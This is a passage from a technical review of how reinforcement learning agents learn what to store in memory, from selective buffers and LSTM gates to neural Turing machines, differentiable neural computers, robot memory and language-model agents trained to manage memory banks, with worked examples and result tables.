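Toro Icarte and colleagues also trained neural networks on six larger tasks, with 30 runs for each memory. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. For comparison, they also ran PPO with an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns its own internal memory.

In two tasks, the agent moves between rooms joined by a featureless hallway, looking for a cookie or for keys. Selective buffers with six slots solved both, while the LSTM did no better than random. In two grid tasks designed to test memory, selective buffers with three slots found good solutions in every run, but about half the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. The last two tasks were the Atari games Pong and Seaquest, where the agent saw one frame at a time. The most recent frames in these games contain nearly everything the agent needs, so a selective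 buffer had little room to improve on a window of recent frames. In Pong, the selective buffer did about as well as the window.

On ordinary processors, training with a buffer of selected observations was also 1.06 to 9.85 times as fast as training with the LSTM. When the buffer stored actions as well, training was slower than with the LSTM in both Atari games, and nearly five times slower in Seaquest.

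These results support selective buffers over free bits, but the comparison is uneven because six stored observations can hold far more information than six bits. The LSTM result is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it depends on the settings Toro Icarte and colleagues found for it.

The slots have another advantage early in training. Suppose an agent stores a useful observation and then, at each of the next ten steps, pushes a new one with probability 0.5. The useful observation survives with probability of about 0.001 if the agent has one slot and 0.62 if it has six, so with six slots the agent often still has it when it's needed. A fixed window of the last six observations would always have lost it by then.

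### Rewarding useful storage

Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, uses a similar buffer with two memory actions, push and skip, and adds a reward for what the buffer contains. The idea is that when many places look alike, a rare observation is more likely to tell the agent where it is. If the buffer has c slots, the extra reward at each step is:

extra reward = β · [Σ (1 − P(o)) − c]

The sum runs over the stored observations, P(o) is how often the agent has seen observation o so far, and β sets the strength of the reward. In effect, the formula penalizes the agent by β for each empty slot and by β · P(o) for each slot that holds an observation o.

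On a direct trip through a load-unload corridor with three places between the stations, the agent makes nine observations: six of the middle, two of the unloading station and one of the loading station. With β at 1, the penalty for keeping a view of the middle in memory is 0.67 per step, compared with 0.11 for a view of the loading station. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the useful observation, the loading station, before it has learned how to use it.

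Demir compared this method with a fixed window, Peshkin and colleagues' free bits, and two LSTM-based learners, averaging the results over 50 runs.

| Task | Push and skip | Window | Free bits | LSTM learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-unload | Learned fastest | Did poorly | Learned more slowly | Both learned more slowly |
| Maze with unreliable moves | Near-optimal with one slot | Did poorly with three slots | Did poorly with three bits | One learned slowly, one failed |
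| Maze with directions shown only at the start | Near-optimal with two slots | Failed | Learned, but did worse | Both failed |

In the last maze, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at later junctions. It learned to keep each direction in memory until it had made that turn, and then to replace it with something else.

Demir also varied β in this maze. Learning was slow without the extra reward, and a β of 0.2 was enough to speed it up. This is the best evidence that the extra reward helps, because the other comparisons also change the memory and the learning algorithm. The LSTM learners mostly used default settings, which Demir suggests may not have suited these tasks.

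The extra reward can lead the agent to store the wrong thing, although Demir argues that it doesn't draw the agent away from its goal because it is never positive. Suppose a useless observation occurs in 1% of steps and a useful one in 20%. With β at 1, keeping the useful one reduces the agent's reward by 0.19 more per step, or 1.9 over ten steps. If the reward for the task is 1, the agent gets more total reward by keeping the useless one. A designer can guard against this by using a small β, or by reducing it to zero during training.

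### Giving credit to a write

An agent receives no immediate reward for writing to memory. The write helps only if the agent preserves the information until it matters and then acts on it.

In the ten-step corridor where each step flips the bit with probability 0.1, writing the correct bit has little effect on reward early in training. Suppose the agent turns right at the junction with probability 0.6 if the bit is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0. After a right signal, writing 1 instead of 0 raises the chance of a correct turn by 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.02. The learner needs about 4,300 episodes with each write to make that difference twice its standard error. If the bit never flipped, 50 episodes with each write would be enough.

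Remembering information for a long time and working out which action deserves credit for a reward (credit assignment) are separate problems. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) measures credit assignment by how many steps pass before the best action starts to outperform the others. It found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could remember for up to 1,500 steps but did not improve long-term credit assignment. In the corridor, a correct turn is rewarded immediately, however long the agent has walked, so the difficulty is in remembering the signal. But if storing the signal is itself an action, that action is rewarded only at the junction, and the agent faces a credit assignment problem as well.

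The learning algorithm affects which choices get credit for a reward. Peshkin and colleagues compared two algorithms on a version of load-unload with a second loading station, where picking up the wrong load leads to a penalty. SARSA(1) moves the value of every choice in the episode toward the reward that followed it, so one exploratory mistake also lowers the value of the good choices around it. VAPS(1) adjusts unlikely choices more, so a choice that the agent makes with probability 0.05 gets 19 times as large an adjustment as one it makes with probability 0.95. Only VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy. However, it doesn't distinguish memory writes from other actions, so an unusual but irrelevant action gets the same large adjustment.

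*Integrating Episodic Memory into a Reinforcement Learning Agent using Reservoir Sampling* (Young, Sutton and Yang, 2018) describes an agent that stores whole past observations. A network gives each observation a weight that determines how likely it is to stay in memory. When the agent recalls an observation and then does better than expected, the learner raises the weight given to similar observations. The learner doesn't have to trace the reward back through every step between storage and recall, because the observation it needs to credit is still in memory.

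Young and colleagues tested this on a chain of ten states in which one state reveals which action is correct at the end. The agent learned to give the uninformative states weights near zero, and its reward was close to perfect after about 25,000 episodes. A version with two decisions took about 50,000. In that version, they had to show the agent whether its first decision had been right. Otherwise the final states would have looked the same whether the first decision was right or wrong, and one-step estimates could not have told them apart, as in the recall task.

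### Choosing a memory and noticing failure

A window is the best choice when the useful information is always recent, because the agent has no write rule to learn. A buffer of selected observations is a better fit when a single observation determines a much later choice and the delay varies. The designer should also store actions when the agent's past choices matter and the observations don't reveal them.

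Abstract bits suit tasks that require the agent to combine many observations. In the packet problem, for example, an agent can count the readings with three bits but not with a three-slot buffer. However, bits are the hardest to learn from reward alone. A designer who has a model of the problem can compute the write rule instead. Without a model, the designer can let the agent push a ready-made summary, such as a running count, in place of the raw observation.

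Several signs suggest that learning has failed. The score may swing between high and low, as Q-learning's did in the recall task, or settle at very different levels in different runs. The agent may store the same thing after signals that require different actions. Constantly rewriting memory can be another sign. Demir's agent changed its memory only at the ends of the load-unload corridor, while the agents with a window or free bits kept changing theirs. But a memory used as a counter has to change often, so the number of changes means little unless the designer knows what the task requires.

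The agent may also learn to store a signal without learning to replace it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces mazes in which old signals go out of date, so an agent can't succeed by keeping the first one.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that doesn't require knowing the hidden states. The learner estimates the same values twice, once by one-step bootstrapping and once from all the rewards that followed. The two estimates agree if the observation and the memory together make the problem Markov. In the recall task, the bootstrapped estimate for starting with action 2 is 0.90, while the estimate from all the rewards is 0.

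A gap doesn't prove that the agent needs more memory, since one slot is enough for the best policy in that task, but it is a reason not to trust one-step estimates. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the memory is sufficient either. Allen and colleagues describe a task in which the agent sees two colors in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down if not. Given only one of the colors, the average reward is zero, so both estimates are zero and there is no gap. Adding one bit of memory with a random write rule almost always reveals one.

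## Recurrent networks and networks with a store they can read and write

The LSTM networks in the previous section, like all recurrent networks, recalculate their whole memory vector after each observation, and they have no push or skip actions. The update formula is the write rule. An LSTM is therefore a controller whose memory state varies continuously instead of taking one of a few discrete values.

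Continuous memory makes training easier because a small change in one of the network's weights only slightly changes the memory and what the agent does later. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, can therefore calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, including the weights that control writing to memory.

### Gates as a write rule

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) explains the LSTM's memory as a running total of gated inputs. The gate is a number that the network computes from the current context. At each step, the network multiplies the new input by the gate and adds the result to the total. When the gate is zero, the total stays the same, so the network can hold a value for any number of steps.

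A memory that can only add is awkward to correct. If the agent stores 1 for a right signal and later sees a left signal, worth −1, the total becomes 0 instead of −1. LSTMs therefore also have a gate for forgetting. In simplified form, the update is:

mₜ₊₁ = keep · mₜ + write · c

Here c is the candidate value to store, and both gates lie between 0 and 1. The network computes the gates from its input and its current memory, so learning when to open and close them amounts to learning a write rule.

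In the corridor task, a perfect network sets keep to 0 and write to 1 when the signal appears, storing 1 for right or −1 for left. In the corridor, it sets keep to 1 and write to 0. At the junction, it turns right if the memory is positive and left if it is negative.

Real gates only come close to 0 and 1. Suppose that in the corridor keep is 0.98 and write is 0.02, and that the sight of the walls happens to produce a proposed value of −1. After a right signal, the memory changes as follows:

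| Steps in the corridor | Memory | Turn at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Right |
| 1 | 0.96 | Right |
| 2 | 0.92 | Right |
| 3 | 0.88 | Right |
| 10 | 0.63 | Right |
| 34 | 0.01 | Right |
| 35 | −0.01 | Left |

If the designer trains this network only on 10-step corridors, it earns full reward and the leak goes undetected. In a 40-step corridor, the network turns the wrong way after every right signal.

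Leaks also slow learning. If keep is 0.9, the effect of the signal on the memory shrinks to 0.35 of its original size after ten steps and to about 0.00003 after 100. The correction that backpropagation sends to the write shrinks by the same factor. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which the LSTM was designed to reduce.

An LSTM with a longer vector can hold more information, but its number of weights grows with the square of the vector's length. Graves and colleagues avoided this growth by giving the network a separate store.

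### Reading, erasing and adding

A neural Turing machine consists of a controller, which is an ordinary neural network, and a table of numbers whose rows are called slots. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of slots, so the designer can add slots without giving the network more weights to learn.

To use the store, the controller produces a weighting w, which assigns each slot a share of its attention. The shares add up to one. If M(i) is the content of slot i, the machine reads a weighted average of all the slots:

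read = Σ w(i) · M(i)

It writes in two stages. It first erases part of each slot and then adds something new:

M′(i) = M(i) · (1 − w(i) · e)

M″(i) = M′(i) + w(i) · a

The controller chooses e, which sets how much to erase, and a, which is the new content. In practice, each slot holds several numbers, and e and a have a separate value for each.

Suppose the delivery robot has two slots, one for the parcel's room and one for the key's room. It sees that someone has moved the parcel from room 4 to room 10, and it updates its store with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, e = 1 and a = 10:

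| Slot | Before | After erasing | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel's room | 4 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Key's room | 7 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

With weights of 1 and 0, the slots would hold 10 and 7. The blurred write leaves the parcel's slot closer to 9 than to 10 and makes the key's slot slightly wrong. If the robot repeats the write ten times, the parcel's slot reaches 10, but the key's slot rises to 8.95. The store is reliable only if the controller learns to concentrate its weights on one slot.

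Graves and colleagues gave the controller two ways to produce a weighting. It can search by content, comparing a pattern with every slot and giving the most weight to the closest matches. It can also search by location, shifting its previous weighting along the table. A shift may blur the weighting, for example by turning a weight of 1 on one slot into weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three neighboring slots. The controller can sharpen the weighting by raising each weight to a power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Squaring the weights in this example raises the middle one to 0.97.

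### What neural Turing machines learned

Graves and colleagues trained the machine by showing it the correct outputs, so it never had to learn from reward. In one task, it was trained to copy sequences of up to 20 random patterns. It could then copy sequences of 120 with only a few errors, while an LSTM began to fail soon after 20. The machine had learned to write each pattern to the next slot, return to the first slot and read the patterns in order.

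In another task, the machine received a list of items and then had to output the item that came after a given one. At the end of each item, it stored a short code for that item in one slot. When given a query, it computed the same code, found the matching slot and moved one slot along. The designers hadn't specified this indexing method. The machine's error was close to zero after about 30,000 training sequences, while an LSTM still made errors after a million.

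These results show that a network can learn to organize a store. They are weaker evidence that it can learn to choose what to put in the store, because 128 slots were enough to hold everything the network was given.

### Tracking, freeing and linking slots

The neural Turing machine keeps no record of which slots are in use. Its successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), appeared in the 2016 paper *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. The DNC's controller can decide at each step whether to write at all (Wayne and Graves, 2016, *Differentiable neural computers*). It can also write to an unused slot, free a slot it no longer needs, and follow links that show the order in which it stored things.

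*Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018) gives formulas for how writing and reading change each slot's usage level u, which is between 0 and 1. Writing to a slot with weight w raises u to u + w − u·w. Reading it with weight r multiplies u by 1 − f·r, where the controller sets f close to 1 if it no longer needs the content.

The DNC ranks the slots from least to most used to find room for new content. A slot's weight is its unused share, 1 − u, multiplied by the usage levels of all the less-used slots. With usage levels of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.99, the weights are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.0003, so nearly all the new content goes into the first slot.

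The links form a second table, which records for each pair of slots the degree to which one was written just after the other. The DNC can follow these links forward or backward to recover a sequence, even if its parts are in scattered slots. Wayne and Graves report that, after training on random networks of connected points, a DNC could answer questions about routes on the London Underground.

Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, found three faults in this design:

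- Freeing a slot lowers its usage level but leaves its content in place, so a search by content can still find the old record.
- Each imprecise write blurs the links, and the blur gets much worse when the DNC follows several links in a row.
- A search compares the whole slot, even when the controller is looking for only one part of it. If a slot holds 16 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the controller searches for one of them, a correct match scores only 0.25 out of 1.

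The first fault matters when the DNC copies many sequences in turn. If it marks the start of each sequence the same way, a later lookup matches both the old mark and the new one, and the network can't distinguish them. Csordás and Schmidhuber changed the DNC so that freeing a slot also erases its contents, and added a way to sharpen the links. With both changes, the network made no errors on a long version of this task that the original DNC couldn't solve. Freeing a slot and erasing its contents are therefore separate memory actions, and a designer may need both.

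### Soft and discrete addressing

Both machines use soft addressing, in which every read and write touches every slot to some degree. This helps training by providing information about slots the controller hardly uses. Suppose the right answer is in slot 2, but the controller puts a weight of 0.9 on slot 1 and 0.1 on slot 2. A soft read contains a little of the right answer, so backpropagation immediately gives a gradient toward putting more weight on slot 2. A controller with discrete addressing reads a single slot. If it chooses slot 2 with probability 0.1, it takes about ten tries to get evidence that slot 2 is better.

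Soft addressing takes a lot of computation, since a soft read of a million slots has to process all of them. It also doesn't eliminate the trap in the corridor task, because training provides almost no information about what to write in a slot that the controller almost never reads.

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, tried discrete addressing. Their controller has a memory tape and a head that can stay in place or move one cell left or right. The controller learned what to write through backpropagation and where to move the head through Reinforce, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

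Reinforce samples a series of moves, observes the total reward and adjusts the probability of each move in proportion to that total. The adjustments are right on average but vary widely. Suppose two moves are equally likely and earn rewards of 10 and 11. The controller's preference for the better move changes by +5.5 when it samples that move and by −5 when it samples the other. The average change is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but the individual changes are at least 20 times as large. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward makes the change +0.25 in both cases.

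Zaremba and Sutskever needed this kind of baseline and two other measures to make learning work. They trained a separate network to predict the reward, and let it read the whole input first so that its prediction could account for how hard each example was. They also credited each move only with the rewards that came after it.

Exploration was another problem. If a controller has to make one particular move out of three at each of ten steps, random moves succeed about once in 59,000 attempts. With 30 steps, they succeed about once in 200 trillion. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore started with short sequences and moved on to longer ones as the controller improved. Without this gradual increase, the controller could not solve several of their tasks beyond a length of about five.

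An LSTM controller solved two of the five tasks. It solved all five only with added direct connections that could copy a symbol from the input to the memory and the output, a design that suits tasks that rearrange symbols but few others. Only one of the five, reversing a sequence after reading it once from start to end, required the memory tape. On a separate sorting task, the controller did reasonably well but relied heavily on its internal memory. A designer who gives an agent two memories therefore has to check which one it uses.

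Each task either worked within 20,000 training updates or didn't work at all. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same pattern. This gives designers a reason to restart a failed run instead of extending it.

### When to write if slots are scarce

A DNC can write at every step, but doing so wastes slots if there are far fewer slots than steps. The controller's internal memory holds the last few observations, so it can wait and store several of them together, though the earliest ones fade if it waits too long.

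Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization*, calculate the best compromise. They assume that all steps are equally important and that each observation fades by a constant factor λ per step until the controller writes. Waiting l steps before a write then preserves this much:

1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(l − 1)

Each extra step of waiting adds less than the one before, so evenly spaced writes are best. With D slots and T steps, the controller should write every T/(D + 1) steps.

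For 50 steps, four slots and λ = 0.9, that means writing every ten steps, which preserves a total of 32.6, compared with 50 if nothing faded. A controller that wrote at every step and always replaced the oldest slot would end up with four nearly identical records of the last few steps and a total of 13.9.

Writing to memory at evenly spaced steps ignores the content of the observations, so Le and colleagues also tested a version with a short cache. This version writes every five steps, and the network learns which of the last five internal states to store. The table gives the accuracy of a DNC with four slots. Every number matters equally in the copying task, while the adding task requires the network to combine numbers from opposite ends of the sequence.

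| When the DNC writes | Copying, 50 steps | Copying, 100 steps | Adding, 50 steps | Adding, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.0% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 22.3% |
| At random times | 47.6% | 37.0% | 83.0% | 22.7% |
| At equal intervals | 97.7% | 69.3% | 84.8% | 50.9% |
| At equal intervals, with a cache | 83.8% | 55.7% | 94.4% | 60.1% |

The random rule writes about as often as the equally spaced one but performs poorly, which shows that the spacing helps, not only the smaller number of writes. The cache hurts when every step matters equally and helps when the network has to select.

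However, the rule can't be used for an agent in an open-ended task, because the designer must know the length of the sequence in advance to set the interval.

### Choosing between kinds of memory

An agent with several stores also has to decide where each observation belongs. Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems*, built an agent with three. Its short-term store holds one observation, such as "Bob's laptop is on the desk at time 42". Before the next one arrives, the agent has to choose one of three memory actions:

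- forget the observation
- move it to the episodic store, which keeps the owner and the time
- move it to the semantic store, which drops both and records only that laptops are found on desks, with a count of how often the agent has stored this

The agent watches a simulated room with 64 people and 16 kinds of object. People put their objects in the usual place half of the time. After each observation, the agent has to say where some object is, and it gets a point for a correct answer. It looks for the most recent matching episode first and, if there is none, uses the strongest general fact.

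A good policy can save space in one store by relying on the other. If the semantic store already links laptops to desks, the agent doesn't need an episode for each laptop on a desk and can keep its episodic slots for exceptions.

With 16 slots in each long-term store, the agent learned to answer 109 of 128 questions correctly on average. When Kim and colleagues filled the semantic store with common knowledge before training, it answered 116. Both versions did better than agents that always used the episodic store, always used the semantic store or chose at random. The experiment doesn't show that learning was necessary, because none of these baselines is a sensible hand-written rule for dividing observations between the stores. The agent also learned only where to put each observation, since Kim and colleagues fixed the rules for retrieving memories and for discarding them when a store is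 full.

### Extracting a finite-state controller

Kim and colleagues' stores are easy to inspect because they contain readable facts. A recurrent network's vector is not readable, but a researcher can try to convert the network into a finite-state controller. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a method with four steps:

1. Train a recurrent network in the usual way.
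2. Train two small networks that compress the memory vector and the observation into a few discrete values and then reconstruct the originals. In the version that *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes, each value is −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert these into the recurrent network, so that it has to work from the reconstructions, and train the result to imitate the original.
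4. Run it and record which discrete memory state follows each combination of memory state and observation. The record is the table of a finite-state controller.

For one player of the Atari game Pong, the 2018 paper reports a controller with three memory states and ten kinds of observation that still played perfectly. So a network can have a large memory but need very little of it. This agrees with Toro Icarte and colleagues' result that a window of recent frames is enough for Pong.

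The extracted controller may behave differently from the network it came from. In the leaky corridor network, one step changes the memory from 1 to 0.96. The compression rounds this back to 1 before the next step, so the extracted controller keeps the signal forever, while the original loses it after 35 steps. Rounding can also remove useful information. If a network counted its steps by the slow decline from 1 to 0.96 to 0.92, the extracted controller could not count them. A researcher should therefore compare the two on long tasks before using the controller to explain the network.

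Merging extracted states that lead to the same behavior makes the controller easier to read, but it can hide information the network has stored. The pig that tested positive twice and the pig that tested positive once would end up in the same state, even if the network represented them differently.

### Robots that write their own summaries

By 2026, robotics researchers were combining several kinds of memory in one system. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) added video and text memory to a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Video records recent details well, such as how the robot just failed to grip a chopstick, but processing many minutes of it takes too much computation. A short text is enough to remember distant events, such as whether the robot has already washed a plate.

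The model has a high-level part and a low-level part:

(next instruction, next memory) = high-level part (current images, current memory, goal)

motor commands = low-level part (recent images, instruction, goal)

The high-level part thus chooses its next memory and its next instruction together. For example, it might add "and picked up a bowl" to the memory "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter". The low-level part never receives the memory, so the memory can affect the robot's movements only through the instruction.

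Torne and colleagues trained the write rule on summaries from a language model rather than on reward. They divided recordings of robot tasks into steps and told the language model which steps had succeeded. It then summarized whatever was still relevant, leaving out details such as the color of each bowl. The high-level part learned to reproduce these summaries, so it learned what the language model considered relevant, which may differ from what helps the robot most.

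In tests, the robot cleaned kitchens and collected ingredients for recipes, tasks that required it to remember events for up to 15 minutes. It did worse without the text memory, because it lost track of completed steps. Without the video memory, it sometimes kept wiping the same surface.

A full list of past instructions also worked much worse than the summary. In the training recordings, people rarely had to repeat a step, so an instruction usually appeared only once. When the robot fails to pick up a bowl, it repeats the instruction, and the list soon looks unlike any the robot saw in training. The summary avoids this because it doesn't change until the robot succeeds.

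Despite its advantage, the summary has the drawback of leaving out failed attempts. The video memory can make up for this over short periods. For instance, a robot that had pulled on the wrong side of a refrigerator door learned to try the other side. But the video in these tests covered at most 54 seconds. Torne and colleagues mention repeated failure at a subtask as something a robot needs long-term memory for, yet their summaries are designed to omit it.

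The evidence for the system as a whole is promising but limited. Each result comes from ten attempts per task or recipe, so a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Torne and colleagues also compared their video memory with simpler ones on their own tasks. In one, the robot had to remember which of four drawers a person had put an object in. A robot without memory can only guess, so it is right a quarter of the time. A memory of the robot's own past positions didn't help much, because the robot hadn't moved the object.

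### Getting a robot to use its memory

The video memory worked noticeably better when Torne and colleagues included it from the start of training than when they added it at the end. *Remember what you did?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a robot that stores a compressed record of its past actions. The researchers trained the memory first, then connected it to the part that chooses actions. When they immediately trained both parts together, the robot succeeded in 46% of attempts, because the early updates destroyed the memory before the action part had learned to use it. When they kept the memory fixed until the action part had adapted, and only then trained both, the robot succeeded in 94% of attempts.

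The same order of training would avoid the trap in the corridor task, because the action rule could learn from a signal the agent already writes correctly. *Remember what you did?* also found that the memory that most accurately reproduced past actions was not the best for choosing new ones.

A designer may not need to train the write rule. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) examines this question for recurrent networks. A network with fixed weights can still keep a fading trace of what it has seen. In the corridor, a memory that keeps 90% of its value at each step still has the right sign after ten steps if nothing interferes, and the action rule only has to learn to read it. But a fixed write rule can't learn to ignore distractions, so this approach suits short delays better than long ones.

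Good performance on a memory task also doesn't prove that a robot uses its memory. *μVLA* (2026) tested this by replacing the contents of a robot's recurrent memory with noise. Performance fell on every task where the robot had been doing reasonably well, so the robot was reading the memory. The memory helped most when the robot planned one movement at a time and had to recall a signal it could no longer see. With long plans, the robot partly bypassed its memory, probably because it could commit to a whole series of movements while the signal was still visible. The plan then carries the information forward, so a designer who counts only the recurrent memory will underestimate how much the robot remembers.

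## Language-model agents trained on task success to manage their own memory

Torne and colleagues' robot learned what to store by copying a language model's summaries. A language model can also learn what to store through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers or finished tasks.

### Why the context window makes memory a choice

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. An agent that searches the web or repairs software adds each command and its result to its context. Once the window is full, some text must be removed, and the rule for choosing what to remove is part of the agent's write rule.

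Old text can reduce an agent's accuracy long before the context window is full. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) had agents research several unrelated questions in one session. With eight questions, a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to manage its memory answered 37.8% correctly. When it saw only the latest 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it answered 47.5% correctly. Discarding old text helped even without checking whether that text was still useful.

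A long context also takes more computation. If each of 40 steps adds 500 tokens, a model that rereads everything at every step processes 410,000 tokens in total, while one that reads only a 1,000-token summary and the latest 500 tokens processes 60,000. Software can narrow this gap by reusing earlier computation, but only for the part of the context before the first change.

Trained agents use four main designs:

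- A fixed-size text, which the agent rewrites in full at every step. MEM1 works this way.
- A bank of entries, which the agent adds, changes and deletes one at a time. A search later fetches the entries that seem relevant. Memory-R1 and Mem-α use banks.
- Edits to the context itself. In Memory as Action, the agent removes chosen records and leaves a note in their place.
- Ordinary files, which the agent writes and reads with the same commands it uses for its other work. The two Coding Agent Memory papers of 2026 use files.

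AgeMem combines a bank with edits to the context.

### Rewriting one text at every step

Zhou, Qu and colleagues introduced MEM1 in 2025. Reinforcement learning trains the model to compress the information in its context into a new text at every step and drop the rest of the context, so the context stays about the same length however long the task lasts.

The drawback is that any rewrite can lose a fact. If each rewrite keeps a particular fact with probability 0.98, the fact has only a 49% chance of lasting through 35 rewrites. An entry in a bank, by contrast, stays as it is until the agent changes it.

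Two rival teams tested MEM1, and it did poorly in both comparisons. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own data, starting from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With eight questions per session, it answered 29.3% correctly, compared with 54.3% for their own system. However, MEM1 processed only about 50,000 tokens per task, while their system processed 82,000.

In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) ran MEM1 on inputs that averaged 207,000 tokens. MEM1 kept only about 210 tokens of memory and averaged a score of 0.07 out of 1. No write rule could fit most of the answers into so little text, so the score reflects the size of the memory more than the effect of rewriting it. Both teams also had less reason to tune MEM1 than their own systems.

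### Training a manager for a bank of entries

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent into a writer, which produces the stored text, and a reader, which uses it to act. For each new piece of information in a conversation, the writer, called the "memory manager", receives related entries from the memory bank and chooses whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. The reader, called the "answer agent", receives 60 entries for each question, picks out the relevant ones and answers.

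To train the manager, Yan and colleagues start with a partly filled bank and a new turn of conversation. The manager chooses an operation, and the software applies it to the bank. An answer agent, which stays fixed during this training, then uses the resulting bank to answer a question. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

This setup avoids two difficulties from earlier sections. The reward arrives soon after the write, which makes credit assignment easier. The reader can already use a good entry, which avoids the trap in the corridor task. However, training doesn't count an operation's effect on later writes.

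### One dialogue, four operations

In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the memory bank already has one entry recording that Andrew adopted a dog from a shelter and named him Buddy, and another recording that he enjoys walking Buddy. In a later conversation, Andrew mentions that he has a new puppy and tells a friend its name is Scout.

An untrained manager treated the new name as a contradiction. It deleted both entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager instead updated the first entry to record that Andrew adopted Buddy and later adopted another dog named Scout.

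Here is what each choice would leave in the bank, and how a competent reader would answer two possible questions:

| Operation | Dogs in the bank | How many dogs has Andrew adopted? | What is his newest dog called? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Buddy and Scout, in separate entries | Two, if the search finds both entries | Scout |
| Update | Buddy and Scout, in one entry | Two | Scout |
| Delete, then add | Scout | One | Scout |
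| Do nothing | Buddy | One | Buddy |

The effect on training depends on which question follows. Yan and colleagues got their best results with GRPO, an algorithm that tries several choices in the same situation and compares their rewards. Each choice gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the algorithm tries each row of the table once, and the search finds both entries after an addition. If the question is how many dogs Andrew has adopted, adding and updating each get an advantage of +1, while deleting and doing nothing each get −1, so the manager becomes less likely to delete the entry about Buddy. But if the question is about the newest dog, deleting that entry gets +0.58, the same as adding or updating, and only doing nothing has a negative advantage. If the question is about Andrew's job, all four choices lead to the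 same answer, so the manager learns nothing.

A careful-looking update can also introduce an error. In another example, Joanna, who is allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur, mentions that she is also allergic to cockroaches. The untrained manager deleted three entries, including one about finding turtles peaceful. The trained manager kept that entry but changed her allergy entry to say that she is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches". Yan and colleagues count this as a success. An exact-match reward would penalize the mistake only if a question depended on it.

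### Results for Memory-R1

Yan and colleagues trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on just 152 questions about long conversations, then tested them on 1,307 others. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 100, that a separate language model gave the answers.

| System | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, the same four operations without training | 45.7 | 53.3 |
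| Imitation of GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Most of the large improvement over Mem0 doesn't require reinforcement learning. Imitating a stronger model accounts for about three quarters of the gain with Llama and nearly all of it with Qwen. PPO scored below imitation with both models, but GRPO scored slightly above it without needing a stronger model to copy.

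Much of the gain also comes from training the answer agent, which reads the memory. In one comparison, this training raised the score from 47.8 to 62.7. In another, it added 15.8 points when GPT-4o-mini managed the memory bank, but only 5.1 when the smaller Llama model did. As in the corridor task, learning to read a memory helps more when its contents are reliable.

### Several stores and a four-part reward

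Wang and colleagues trained an agent to write to a larger memory with three parts. A core text of at most 512 tokens always stays in the agent's context. The other two parts are a list of facts and a list of dated events, neither of which has a fixed size limit. The agent reads a long input piece by piece, and after each piece it can insert, update or delete any number of entries in the lists. It can change the core text only by rewriting it.

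Training affects only the writer. A standard keyword search finds entries for each question, and a larger model that doesn't change answers from them. The writer's reward is:

reward = answers + valid commands + 0.05 · compression + 0.1 · content

The first term is the score on questions about the whole input. The second is the share of memory commands that run correctly. Compression is 1 minus the ratio of memory length to input length. For the last term, another language model checks whether each write is sensible, so the agent gets a reward for individual writes as well as for the final result.

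The compression term rewards the agent for keeping its memory short. With a weight of 0.05, shrinking the memory from 60% to 40% of the input raises the reward by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, as much as one more correct answer out of 100. With a weight of 0.4, the same reduction would raise the reward as much as eight more correct answers. When Wang and colleagues increased the weight to 0.4, the average memory fell from 7,900 to 3,600 tokens, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Removing the content term lowered the score to 0.54.

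They started from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on 562 inputs of at most 30,000 tokens. On validation data, training raised its average score from 0.39 to 0.64, while GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.52 with the same memory and no training. On a separate benchmark with much longer inputs, the results were:

| Method | Average score | Tokens stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mem-α | 0.59 | 129,000 |
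| Keyword search in the original text | 0.50 | 207,000 |
| The most text that fits in a 32,000-token window | 0.46 | 33,000 |
| MemAgent, which keeps one short text | 0.20 | 920 |

Mem-α's memory was thus well over half as long as the text it received. It learned mainly to organize information for later search, rather than to select a small part of it. Keyword search over the original text still scored higher on questions about long chat histories (0.58 against 0.52).

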